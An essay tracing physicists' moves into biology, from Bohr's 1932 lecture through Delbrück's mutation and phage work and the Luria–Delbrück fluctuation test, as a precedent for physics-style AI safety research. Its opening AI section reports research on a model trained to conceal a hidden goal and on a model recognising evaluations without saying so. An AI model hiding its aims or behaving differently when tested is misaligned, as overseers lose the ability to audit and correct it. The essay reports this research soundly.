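# How earlier waves of physicists reshaped biology, as a precedent for AI safety research

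## What is being compared, and the terms needed

From the 1930s onwards, several groups of physicists moved into biology. They brought X-ray equipment, a habit of counting and measuring, a liking for very simple organisms, and the hope of finding general laws of life. Some of this failed, but some helped found molecular biology, which explains living things through the structure of their large molecules. In the past decade or so, many physicists have moved into artificial intelligence, and some now work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

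What do physicists tend to get right and wrong when they enter a field that has no settled theory, and does the answer help in judging physics-style work on AI safety? Biology is a useful case because enough time has passed to see which of their approaches worked. But according to Scientific American's *Physicists in Biology; And Other Quirks of the Genomic Age*, biology after the Second World War was unexplored, much like physics just after the invention of quantum theory, when, in Paul Dirac's quip, "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries". If so, part of the physicists' success came from the state of biology at the time, and clever people from some other field might have done as well.

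A wave means a period in which many physicists took up the problems of another field, bringing shared methods and assumptions. The shared assumptions distinguish a wave from a series of individual career changes. Smith's *Origins of molecular neurobiology* describes one such assumption. Physics had just been through a revolution in its foundations, and several leading physicists concluded that biology was ready for a similar one. Two decades after molecular biology took off, some of the same people decided that its major problems were solved and moved on to the nervous system.

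### Genes, proteins and viruses

A gene is a unit of heredity that parents pass to their offspring. For example, a gene can determine whether a plant's flowers are white or purple. Genes are made of DNA or, in some viruses, its close chemical relative RNA. DNA is a long chain molecule with one of four chemical units, called bases, at each link. The order of the bases in a gene determines the order of the amino acids that are chained together to form a protein, and this order largely determines the shape the protein folds into. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and a badly folded protein works poorly or not at all. A mutation is a change in the genetic sequence that later copies inherit.

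A virus is little more than a set of genes in a protein coat. It can reproduce only inside a living cell, whose machinery makes the copies. A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria.

None of this was settled when the first physicists arrived. The historian Olby (1990) recounts in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that researchers in the 1930s and 1940s generally thought genes were made of protein and gave DNA a minor supporting role. The open questions were basic. Harold Varmus, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, listed them in a 1999 lecture to physicists: what physical form hereditary information takes, how a dividing cell copies it, and how it changes in a mutation.

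### Networks, weights and aims

A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers that stand for a text or an image go in, pass through many layers of simple arithmetic, and come out as other numbers, for instance a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the calculation, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, measures the network's error on examples (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the change, and repeats. In symbols:

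θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction and steepness of the loss's fastest increase, and η for the number that sets the step size. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

Developers choose the data, the task, the layout of the network and the learning rule, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its plain-language account *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that language models arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Yet Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can record every weight and every intermediate value at every step of training. They argue that the models are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. In the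 1930s, by contrast, biologists could not see a gene at all.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. An "aim" here is any outcome that the system reliably steers towards, whether or not it has a mind. At an Oxford physics seminar that Lee (2026) wrote up in *Morning of Theoretical Physics*, the researcher Anders Sandberg split the alignment problem into three questions: what is the system for, is it safe, and is it beneficial? Physics could plausibly help with safety. At the same seminar, the physicist Ard Louis compared today's language models to steam engines, which engineers built long before the theory of thermodynamics made them safer and more efficient. But the question about benefit includes who decides what counts as a benefit, and it's hard to see what physics can offer there.

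Alignment is hard partly because a model's weights contain no entry stating its aims, and nobody has a general procedure for working out those aims from the numbers. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal, and that tended not to disclose the goal when asked about it directly. A model's account of itself can also be wrong without any concealment. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, but when researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

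Watching the model's behaviour in tests also has a weakness, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently in the two. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that translates a network's internal activity, otherwise just lists of numbers, into ordinary sentences. They used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this.

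The remaining option, mechanistic interpretability, is to try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The researchers had a Claude model name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. To find out whether it had memorised the answer or identified Texas as an intermediate step, they looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable concept. They found a group of features for Texas that linked the ones for Dallas to the ones for Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This showed that the model did use a Texas step, although memorised shortcuts operated alongside it. The method gave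 satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Researchers disagree about how hard neural networks are to read. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that the field gave up too early on single neurons, the small units that make up each layer. The earlier view was that most neurons respond to many unrelated things. In preliminary audits of one open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses have one main job. Even if that holds up, a list of what each part responds to would fall far short of explaining what the whole system aims at. Biology was in a similar position in 1999, when Varmus said that the genes, RNAs and proteins were coming into view, but a sense of how their functions fit together was lacking.

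Two of the leading teams have adopted less ambitious goals for now. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's group has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining networks, towards work that can help safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

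AI researchers already compare their own field with biology. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to become the "physics" of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its "biology". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues liken training to evolution, because both are simple processes with intricate products, and they liken their own tools to microscopes. Physicists also hold senior posts in the AI industry, and they include several of Anthropic's founders, according to the Chinese news feature *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (周, 2026).

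### People, instruments, methods and theories

Physics can contribute people, instruments, ways of doing experiments, and theories to biology. These succeeded at different rates, so it makes more sense to examine each wave on all four than to ask whether "physics" helped biology.

Physicists were a minority among the founders of molecular biology. On Olby's list of founders, Francis Crick, Max Delbrück and Maurice Wilkins trained as physicists. William Astbury, Rosalind Franklin and Linus Pauling trained in both physics and chemistry, and the rest came from chemistry, medicine or biology. Olby found that only the physicists who immersed themselves in biology had a major influence on it. Leo Szilard, a physicist who moved into biology himself, thought that he and the others brought an attitude, the conviction that "mysteries can be solved", rather than any particular skill. Varmus quotes this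 with approval. Szilard's theory is flattering and hard to test, but it fits Olby's finding that what the physicists did after they arrived mattered more than what they already knew.

Instruments have the clearest record of reshaping biology. Olby judges X-ray crystallography to be the most important contribution from physics, though even that was a hybrid of physics and crystallography. A researcher passes X-rays through a crystal or fibre, the atoms scatter the beam into a pattern, and the researcher uses the pattern to work out how the atoms are arranged. Franklin and Wilkins made such images of DNA. According to Caltech Magazine's *Biology through the Eyes of a Physicist*, the cross-shaped pattern in them suggested a helix and helped Watson and Crick work out the structure in 1953. Instruments presumably spread easily between fields in part because people can use them without sharing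 the maker's opinions. The equivalent in AI is less clear. Raw measurements there are already very easy to get, but tools that turn them into something a person can understand are scarce.

Credit for experimental methods is harder to assign. Varmus credits Delbrück and the physicists he attracted with a quantitative, analytic approach, and with reducing heredity to a problem about viruses that was simple enough to solve. But Olby points out that some of the most important methods came from within the life sciences. Virologists had the plaque count, which measures how many viruses are in a sample by counting the clear spots they leave on a layer of bacteria. Biochemists supplied radioactive tracers and chromatography, which separates mixtures of molecules, and they have complained ever since that histories leave them out.

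Theories contributed the least, at any rate to the founding of molecular biology. A few physicists hoped that studying life would reveal new physical laws, but Olby finds only two molecular biologists who seem to have been motivated by that hope, Delbrück and Gunther Stent. Varmus, who is generous to physicists throughout, says that those who worked in molecular genetics "were not really doing physics".

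Historians disagree about how to tell this story. Pnina Abir-Am sees it as a kind of imperialism, in which physicists used their command of instruments to conquer biology, a lower-status science. Olby accepts that status played a part but is not convinced that the physicists lacked biological ideas. He also points out that success stories leave out the ideas scientists later rejected, which matters more for anyone using biology as a precedent. A tally taken from popular histories will make the physicists look better than they were, because failed programmes are the most likely to be missing.

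### Three ideas that recur

A model system is something people study because it is convenient, in the hope that the results carry over to other cases, though they may not. In biology it is an organism or a virus. Viruses appealed to the early molecular biologists because they were the smallest things that could replicate, given a host cell, and because chemists could crystallise some of them and analyse them like any other substance. In AI a model system is usually a small network, or one with a known flaw. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use "model organisms", networks deliberately trained to misbehave in a particular way, to develop auditing methods that detect such behaviour from the weights. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, occur in nature, but researchers put the flaws in these networks, and flaws that arise on their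 own may look different.

A simplifying assumption deliberately leaves out a feature of the real system, or treats it as uniform, so that the model can be solved. Every map relies on such simplifications, and Simon and colleagues remark that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and of little use. A metro map leaves out the true distances between stations, so it helps passengers work out where to change trains but is a bad guide to whether they should walk. An omission is a problem only when the question at hand depends on what was left out, and physicists new to a field are often badly placed to know whether it does.

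Universality is the finding that systems with different details obey the same large-scale law. If you repeatedly toss a hundred coins and count the heads, or roll a hundred dice and add up the spots, the totals form the same bell-shaped curve in both cases, apart from its centre and width. In Simon and colleagues' description, most details "wash out" as one zooms out. A theorist can then study the easiest system in the family and get the right answer for all of them. But universality holds only under certain conditions. If one die counts for more than all the others put together, the bell curve disappears. Even when a law about totals or averages holds, it may not capture what someone cares about. For instance, a hidden goal that affected one conversation in a million would barely change a network's average error.

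## Physicists look for new laws in living matter, 1932 to 1945

On 15 August 1932 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr opened a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen with a lecture published as *Light and Life* (1933). He began with a recent problem in physics. According to classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate energy continually and spiral inwards until the atom collapses. Atoms don't collapse, and physicists made more progress once they stopped trying to derive this stability from the older laws. They took the quantum of action, a smallest possible size for any physical process, as a given. Bohr suggested that biologists should likewise treat life as an elementary fact to start from.

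Bohr applied his idea of complementarity to organisms. The idea is that two descriptions can each be needed although nobody can apply them together. For example, one kind of apparatus shows light behaving as a wave and another shows it behaving as particles, but no apparatus shows both at once. In a 1955 address, reprinted in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, Bohr still expected that any experiment precise enough to satisfy an atomic physicist would be "incompatible with the display of life". He therefore thought biologists would need both a mechanical description and one in terms of purpose.

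It isn't clear how a biologist could have used this idea. Cozzoli (2024), in *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics*, points out that Bohr never turned it into a research programme, and that if life is a starting point, it's hard to see how anything more basic could explain it. The analogy also has a weakness, because physicists accepted the quantum for letting them calculate measurable quantities, such as the energy levels of atoms, whereas nobody could calculate anything from the elementary fact of life.

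Max Delbrück, a young German theorist who had spent six months in Bohr's laboratory, heard the lecture and later said it changed the course of his life. According to *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball* (Wellems, 2010), Delbrück hoped that studying organisms closely would reveal paradoxes like the ones that had led to quantum theory. Some of his followers thought Bohr was promising new laws of physics. *The influence of Niels Bohr on Max Delbrück* (McKaughan, 2005) argues that they misread Bohr. His claim was about the limits of physical description, and it was Schrödinger who later hoped for new laws.

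### Counting mutations

Delbrück's first work in biology grew out of seminars at his family's home in Berlin. According to Chisholm (2014), in *Deep Reads*, the seminars were for scientists the Nazis had recently expelled from their posts. They led to *Über die Natur der Genmutation und der Genstruktur* ("On the Nature of Gene Mutation and Gene Structure"), a 1935 paper by the geneticist Timoféeff-Ressovsky, the radiation physicist Zimmer and the theoretical physicist Delbrück. Historians call it the Three-Man Paper.

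The geneticist, Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, counted mutations in fruit flies using a method that the American geneticist Hermann Muller had invented. A male fly passes his single X chromosome, one of the long structures that carry the genes, to his daughters. Timoféeff-Ressovsky irradiated males and mated them with females carrying a special X chromosome that kills any son who inherits it. A daughter with one special X and one irradiated X normally loses half her sons, and the survivors all carry the irradiated X. If the radiation has caused a lethal mutation on that chromosome, the other half die too. The experimenter can therefore look for cultures without males instead of inspecting flies for subtle changes.

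Without radiation, about 0.1% of cultures showed a mutation. The figure rose to 2.1% at a dose of 750 röntgens, 8.6% at 3,000 and 15.6% at 6,000. (The röntgen, or r, measures radiation by how many atoms it ionises, or strips of an electron.) The mutation rate was proportional to the dose, with a slight flattening at high doses because two lethal mutations on one chromosome look like one. Spreading the dose out made no detectable difference. A dose of 3,600 r produced mutations in 11.0% of cultures when given in fifteen minutes, 11.5% in six hours and 11.1% in six short daily sessions. X-rays and gamma rays from radium had the same effect at equal doses.

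Karl Zimmer, the radiation physicist, interpreted these results with hit theory, which treats radiation as random shots at small targets. If one hit is enough to cause a mutation, the number x of mutated genes among a irradiated ones is

x = a(1 − e^(−kD))

where D is the dose and k the sensitivity of the target. If a mutation takes two hits, the formula becomes

x = a[1 − e^(−kD)(1 + kD)]

At low doses the one-hit formula is close to akD, so doubling the dose doubles the number of mutations. The two-hit formula is close to a(kD)²/2, so doubling the dose quadruples the number. The fly results fit the one-hit formula. Starting from the 8.6% at 3,000 r, it gives 16.4% at 6,000 r, and the measured value was 15.6 ± 1.8%.

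Zimmer also worked out what a hit was. If it were the absorption of a whole quantum of radiation, gamma rays would be much less effective than X-rays, because the same dose contains far fewer quanta. He estimated that if it were the passage of a fast electron, gamma rays would be about eight times as effective as X-rays. Since the two were equally effective, he concluded that a hit was a single ionisation, or a similar disturbance of a single atom.

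### From the target to the gene

Delbrück estimated how near an ionisation has to be to cause a mutation, using one that changes a fly's normal red eyes to a paler colour called eosin. At 6,000 röntgens this mutation appeared in about one sex cell in 7,000, so by proportion it would become likely in any given cell at 6,000 × 7,000 = 42 million röntgens. One röntgen causes about 2 × 10¹² ionisations in a cubic centimetre of tissue, so 42 million cause nearly 10²⁰. A cubic centimetre contains about 10²³ atoms, so the radiation has to ionise roughly one atom in a thousand before the mutation becomes likely. In other words, one ionisation is enough if it falls within a region of about a thousand atoms, a cube some two nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across.

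The three authors didn't call this the size of the gene, but others were less careful. Paul and Krimbas, in *Nikolai V. Timofeeff-Ressovsky*, credit Timofeeff-Ressovsky with the first measurement of a gene, and Schrödinger also took a gene to have about a thousand atoms. A thousand atoms is far too few. They make up about fifteen base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder, and the gene for an average protein has more than a thousand base pairs.

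The mismatch arises partly because the calculation concerned a single specific change, which need not involve the whole gene. More fundamentally, radiation also acts indirectly. Cells are mostly water, and X-rays break water molecules into highly reactive fragments that can drift a short way and damage DNA the radiation itself missed. Cells then repair much of the damage. The size of the target therefore depends on how far the fragments travel and how well cells repair the damage, as well as on the gene.

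Timoféeff-Ressovsky and colleagues had tested for indirect action. They irradiated females, mated them with untreated males, and looked for mutations in the males' X chromosomes. They found mutations in 0.16%, against 0.19% in untreated controls and 8.8% in chromosomes irradiated directly. The experiment was sensible, but the reactive fragments last only a tiny fraction of a second and were gone long before the untreated sperm arrived. The dose curve could not rule out indirect action either, because if one ionisation in nearby water can cause one mutation, the curve is the same straight line as for a direct hit. A good fit to the one-hit formula was evidence of how many events were needed, but the researchers also took it as evidence of where the event happened.

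### The gene as a molecule

Delbrück conceded at the start of his part of the paper that geneticists had built an exact science by counting offspring, without using any of the physicist's units, and that one could reasonably argue for keeping physics out of it. But he thought physics could explain why genes stay the same for generation after generation, even though heat keeps all the atoms in a cell jostling.

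He proposed that a gene is a group of atoms in a fixed arrangement, and that a mutation is a jump to a different stable arrangement. An energy barrier separates the two. Now and then the random motion of heat happens to concentrate enough energy in one place to get over it, at an average rate of

W = Z e^(−U/kT)

Here Z is the rate at which the atoms vibrate, about 10¹⁴ times a second, U is the height of the barrier, and kT is the typical energy of heat motion (k is a physical constant, unrelated to the k in Zimmer's formulas). Because U is in the exponent, a small change in it greatly changes how long the arrangement lasts. With a barrier of 30 times kT, the arrangement lasts about a tenth of a second. At 50 times kT it lasts sixteen months, and at 60 times, 30,000 years. The same kind of bond could therefore account both for genes that hardly ever mutate and for genes that mutate often.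 A single ionisation releases about 30 electronvolts, some twenty times the energy needed to cross the barrier.

This picture could be tested against measured mutation rates. If genes with very different natural mutation rates differ only slightly in their barriers, an ionisation should supply more than enough energy to cross any of them, and X-rays should affect the genes about equally. One mutation arose naturally in about 1 sex cell in 300,000 and another in about 1 in 12,000, a 25-fold difference. Under X-rays the rates were 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 1,800. The gap narrowed, as predicted, although each natural rate was based on only three mutations and the authors admitted that their material was meagre. The effect of temperature also fitted the picture. Flies kept ten degrees warmer mutated about five times as fast, after a correction for their quicker development, which is close to what the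 formula gives for a barrier of about 50 times kT.

X-rays could also turn some mutant genes back to normal, so the radiation wasn't simply destroying genes. The authors used these reversals to argue that a gene is a single unit, not a bundle of identical molecules. In a bundle, a hit on any of the molecules could cause the mutation, but only a hit on the altered one could undo it, so reversals should be much rarer than the original mutations. For some genes, reversals and mutations were about equally common.

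Its authors acknowledged that the model left out how genes copy themselves. This mattered because many natural mutations are copying errors and have nothing to do with a gene at rest jumping over a barrier. Still, the model's central idea, that a gene is a stable molecule and a mutation is a change in its structure, was right. Chisholm considers the paper superseded in many places but worth rereading for its rigour. The protein crystallographer Max Perutz was warmer about Delbrück's section. *Timofeeff-Ressovsky Publishes One of the Key Conceptual Papers in the Early History*, an entry on the website History of Information, quotes his verdict that its "carefully worded predictions have stood the test of time".

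None of this required complementarity or a new law. Delbrück had come to biology looking for a paradox, but his first result made the gene look more like ordinary chemistry. Cozzoli reports that Delbrück didn't feel he had made real progress with Bohr's idea.

### Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*

For many years the Three-Man Paper was nearly impossible to get hold of. Most people learned about Delbrück's model from a short popular book by Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. He based the book on lectures he gave in Dublin in 1943.

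In *What Is Life?* (1944), Schrödinger observed that the familiar laws of physics describe averages. The pressure of a gas is steady because a vast number of molecules contribute to it. With n molecules, random fluctuations are typically about 1/√n of the total, which is 0.1% for a million molecules but about 3% for a thousand. If a gene contains only a thousand or so atoms, averaging can't keep it constant, yet families pass on the same traits for centuries.

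To explain the gene's stability, Schrödinger relied on Delbrück's model, in which strong bonds hold the atoms in place as they do in a solid. But an ordinary crystal repeats one small pattern, which leaves almost no room for variety. He proposed that the chromosome fibre is an "aperiodic crystal", as solid as other crystals but without the repetition.

The irregular pattern could then serve as a "code-script" that determines how the organism develops. He used Morse code to show that a small structure could hold enough variety. Two signs, dot and dash, in groups of up to four give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 different letters. Three signs in groups of up to ten give 88,572.

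Schrödinger called this way of working "order from order". Elsewhere in physics, regular behaviour comes from the disorderly motion of huge numbers of atoms. In a cell, one well-ordered group of atoms, present in a single copy or very few, produces orderly events throughout the organism. He thought this was unprecedented, and he expected living matter to involve "other laws" of physics, still undiscovered but compatible with the known ones. Unlike Bohr, he wanted these laws to explain life, and he gave quantum uncertainty no role in the explanation.

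The book's best-known phrase, "negative entropy", comes from a separate argument. Entropy is a measure of disorder, and by the second law of thermodynamics the total never decreases. Schrödinger explained that an organism nevertheless keeps itself in order by feeding on "negative entropy". It takes in well-ordered material as food and gives off heat and waste, so the disorder it creates outside more than offsets the order it maintains inside. This is consistent with the second law and needs no new physics. Some physicists objected that he should have written about free energy, the energy available to do work. He replied in a later note that he would have done so if he had been writing for them alone.

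### What the critics said

Perutz severely criticized Schrödinger's book in 1987. Gratzer (2011), in *Biophysics*, quotes his conclusion that the true parts weren't original and that "most of what was original was known not to be true" even when the book was written. Perutz thought that chemistry, which Schrödinger had largely ignored, resolves the apparent conflict between life and the statistical laws of physics. This objection is strong because chemists already knew that the bonds of a single large molecule can hold at body temperature, and that enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions, work one molecule at a time. A cell can use such molecules to produce order from order without any further law.

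Schrödinger's idea of the code-script was also flawed, because he described the chromosomes as both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. Chromosomes contain instructions for making the cell's machinery, but they are not that machinery, and a fertilised egg needs a working set of machinery from the start.

Delbrück reviewed the book cautiously. According to Cozzoli, he warned that it might dissatisfy readers because it didn't advance the understanding of any specific cellular mechanism, though he thought its discussion of types of natural law might be clarifying. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller, whom Cozzoli also quotes, concluded that later developments dissolved Schrödinger's paradox and that Schrödinger made no research suggestions that proved useful.

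Its defenders reply that the book posed the right question. Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026), in *The power of theory in the life sciences*, accept that Schrödinger had no new data, but argue that he narrowed the search by saying the hereditary material had to be stable, and irregular enough to carry a code. That seems fair, since researchers could check a candidate molecule against this description. But Fine and colleagues go too far when they add that the double-helix model of DNA would not have been possible without the preceding change in thinking. *Perspectives*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, notes that Oswald Avery identified the hereditary material just as the book was coming out, so he can't have owed the idea to Schrödinger. Astbury had been taking X-ray images of DNA since the 1930s.

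The book's influence on careers is easier to establish. The same essay describes how Maurice Wilkins, disillusioned with physics after working on the atomic bomb, was looking for a new field when the book's idea of an aperiodic crystal caught his interest.

### Whether the false hope helped

Nobody found the new laws. Wellems writes that Delbrück never found his paradoxes and came to think that all dynamic systems in biology follow the existing laws of physics and chemistry. By the 1970s Delbrück was calling Bohr's question "a dead issue" in ordinary biochemistry. Much later, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman answered Schrödinger by arguing that no laws entail how life evolves.

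Even so, Wellems calls Delbrück's search extraordinarily fruitful, and it has become a standard example of a mistaken hope that led to good experiments. But it's unclear how much the hope contributed, because the fly experiments didn't depend on anybody expecting new physics. Muller had argued since the early 1920s that mutations were the best route to the nature of the gene, and he published his first successful X-ray experiments on flies in 1927, five years before Bohr's lecture. The Three-Man Paper credits him for this.

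Mario Ageno, an Italian physicist who translated Schrödinger's book in 1947, had much the same hope but a very different career. He set out to build a physical model of a very simple organism that would explain the step from non-living to living matter. Like Delbrück, he worked on phages, but Cozzoli describes his research on them in the 1970s as inconclusive, and Ageno never published it. Ageno blamed a lack of equipment, which may be partly right, but his case suggests that the hope alone was not enough to produce results.

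Delbrück went into biology because of this hope, but it explains little about why the 1935 paper was good. The paper had a geneticist's reliable way of counting mutations and a model that made predictions about those counts. Delbrück later chose to study the fungus *Phycomyces* because he was searching for complementarity, and he left the phages to his students. He spent the last quarter-century of his career on the fungus, in Chisholm's words, "to little avail".

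## A virus of bacteria as the test system, 1938 to 1953

Delbrück left Berlin in 1937 for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he meant to learn fruit fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993) recounts that Delbrück found the field's jargon too hard to pick up in a reasonable time. He then missed a seminar on phages by Emory Ellis, a Caltech researcher, and went to ask Ellis what it had covered.

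Ellis showed Delbrück how to count phages by their plaques, the clear spots they leave on a layer of bacteria. Each plaque starts from a single phage, whose offspring infect and burst the surrounding cells within hours. Delbrück later said this was "beyond my wildest dreams", because it allowed simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology".

The Three-Man Paper had left out how genes copy themselves, and phages seemed to do little besides copy themselves. One phage enters a bacterium, and about half an hour later a hundred or more come out, whereas fruit flies take about ten days to produce a new generation. A researcher can also test a hundred million bacteria in a single dish. Muller had suggested phages as a model of the gene as early as 1922. Delbrück was betting that something so small would be simple and that a gene in a virus would work like a gene in a fly, though he couldn't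 be sure of either in 1938.

The counting method was already about twenty years old. *From plaques to pocks* traces it to Félix d'Hérelle, one of the discoverers of phages, and to the Australian Macfarlane Burnet, who confirmed that plaques were a valid measure of phage numbers and improved the sampling. Burnet then changed fields, and Martin Schlesinger, another leading phage researcher, died in 1936. Neither left successors, so Delbrück entered a field with good tools and very few rivals.

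### The one-step growth experiment

Ellis had drawn growth curves for phages before Delbrück joined him, and they refined the method in a joint paper in 1939. They mixed phages with a large excess of bacteria, so that few cells took in more than one phage, and allowed a few minutes for the phages to attach. Then they diluted the mixture heavily so that newly released phages would seldom meet another cell. Otherwise, the new phages would infect other bacteria at once and the generations would overlap. Every few minutes they spread a sample on a dish of bacteria, and later they counted the plaques.

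At first the count stays flat, although phages are multiplying inside the cells. An infected cell that bursts on the dish releases all its phages in one place, so it makes one plaque however many phages it holds. Luria and Latarjet give the length of this flat stretch, called the latent period, as 21 minutes for a phage called T2 at 37 °C. Then the cells in the mixture begin to burst, each released phage makes its own plaque, and the count climbs until every infected cell has burst. The burst size is the average number of phages a cell releases, calculated by dividing the final count by the initial one. If equal samples give 50 plaques at the start and 5,000 at the end, the burst size is 100.

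Ellis and Delbrück also devised a single-burst experiment, because an average can hide large differences between cells. They diluted the infected bacteria so far that most tubes received none and most of the others received only one. They then counted the phages in each tube to find the yield of individual cells, which varied widely.

The electron microscopist Thomas Anderson, whom Hayes quotes, remembered Delbrück's first phage papers as a "little green island of logic in the mud-flat" of a confused literature. The one-step curve required only the dilution and some careful arithmetic, not a new theory of life. It is still in use, and *Rage against the mean* (2026) describes it as a fundamental technique for studying phages that burst their hosts.

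### The fluctuation test

When phages infect a liquid culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the cells burst. Hours or days later, it often turns cloudy again as phage-resistant bacteria multiply. Their descendants remain resistant even if they are never exposed to the phage. D'Hérelle thought the phage induced this resistance. Burnet and others thought a few cells had mutated before the phage arrived, and that the phage merely killed the rest.

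The answer mattered well beyond phages because many biologists doubted that bacteria had genes like those of other organisms. Zaritsky and Woldringh recall in *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* (2015) that bacteriology was known as "The Last Stronghold of Lamarckism", the doctrine that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

The obvious experiments can't distinguish the two theories, because the only way to test a bacterium for resistance is to expose it to the phage, and the survivors' descendants will be resistant on either theory. If mutants build up before exposure, their share of a growing culture should rise with time, so Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee with some training in physics, tried to measure that share. His figures varied so much from day to day that they seemed useless. Then, at a faculty dance at Indiana University in February 1943, he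 watched a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine and suddenly hit the jackpot, and realised that the variation might be the evidence he was looking for. For *Mutations of bacteria from virus sensitivity to virus resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943), Delbrück developed the theory and Luria did the experiments.

Suppose that the virus induces resistance. Each of the N bacteria in a culture then has the same small chance p of surviving the attack, whatever happens to its relatives, and

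mean number of survivors = Np

variance = Np(1 − p) ≈ Np

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Because p is tiny, the variance is almost equal to the mean. If the average is 25 survivors, nearly all cultures should have between 15 and 35.

Now suppose instead that bacteria mutate while the culture is growing, with a chance u per cell per generation. The culture doubles with each generation, so k generations before the end it had N/2^k cells, and about uN/2^k of them mutated. Each of those mutants has since grown into a family of 2^k resistant cells. Mutations from that generation therefore contribute

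to the mean: (uN/2^k) × 2^k = uN

to the variance: (uN/2^k) × (2^k)² = uN × 2^k

A mutation ten generations before the end is about a thousand times rarer than one at the end, but it leaves about a thousand times as many resistant cells. Every generation therefore contributes equally to the mean number of resistant cells, but the contribution to the variance doubles with each generation further back. Most cultures should contain few resistant bacteria, and an occasional one should contain a huge number, like the payouts of a slot machine.

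An experiment with only a few cultures will probably miss the rarest jackpots. Delbrück allowed for this by leaving out mutations so early that none was likely among C cultures. With an average of m mutations per culture, his formulas become

mean ≈ m ln(Cm)

variance ≈ Cm²

For ten cultures with 100 mutations each, for example, the variance would be about 145 times the mean.

Luria started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria, so few that a resistant one was very unlikely to be among them. He let the cultures grow until they stopped, spread the bacteria on dishes covered with phage, and counted the colonies that survived. To check the method, he took repeated samples from a single well-mixed culture, where both theories predict a variance equal to the mean. The table gives some of Luria and Delbrück's results.

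| Resistant colonies in | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| ten samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| ten samples from another single culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| nine separate cultures | 26.8 | 1,217 |
| twelve separate cultures | 30 | 6,620 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

The counts for the nine cultures were 10, 18, 125, 10, 14, 27, 3, 17 and 17. Among the twelve cultures, five had no resistant colonies and one had 303. The set of 87 is the most striking. Its cultures averaged 28.6 resistant cells, yet Luria found 29 cultures with none. If the virus had induced the resistance, an average that high would leave fewer than one culture in a trillion without resistant cells.

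These empty cultures also give the mutation rate. Jackpots come from the multiplication of mutants, but the mutations themselves are rare independent events, so the proportion of cultures with no mutation at all is

p₀ = e^(−m)

Here p₀ = 29/87 = 0.33, which makes m = −ln 0.33 = 1.10 mutations per culture. Each culture held 2.4 × 10⁸ bacteria, so

rate per division = ln 2 × m/N = 0.69 × 1.10/(2.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 0.32 × 10⁻⁸

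or about three mutations in a billion cell divisions. (The factor ln 2 is there because the paper's unit of time is 1.44 divisions.) The advantage of this method is that it doesn't matter how large the mutant families have grown.

The mutation theory did not fit the data exactly. In the set of 87, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 2.8 times the mean, while the formula predicted 1.5 times. When Luria and Delbrück estimated the mutation rate from the average number of resistant cells instead of from the cultures that had none, they got a figure about five times as high. They traced both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations, and suggested that one of their simplifying assumptions might be at fault, such as that the mutation rate stays the same when growth slows down. But they didn't need an exact fit to decide between the two theories. On the rival theory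 the variance should have equalled the mean, and in the set of 87 it was more than 200 times as large.

The test showed that resistant cells come in families that already exist when the virus arrives. The paper explicitly left open whether the mutants escape infection or survive it. Luria and Delbrück also said that it remained to be seen whether their finding was the general rule. Their caution was wise, because some bacteria have a defence called CRISPR, which stores a piece of an invading virus's DNA and passes the resulting immunity on to the cell's descendants, much as d'Hérelle's theory required. Given such later discoveries about bacterial defences, Greenspan and Kukan (2024) remark in *Historical Highlight* that another strain of bacteria might have given results that were harder to interpret. According to *What is mutation?*, bacteria also raise their mutation rate in response to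 stresses such as starvation, so mutation isn't always as independent of circumstances as the 1943 experiment suggested.

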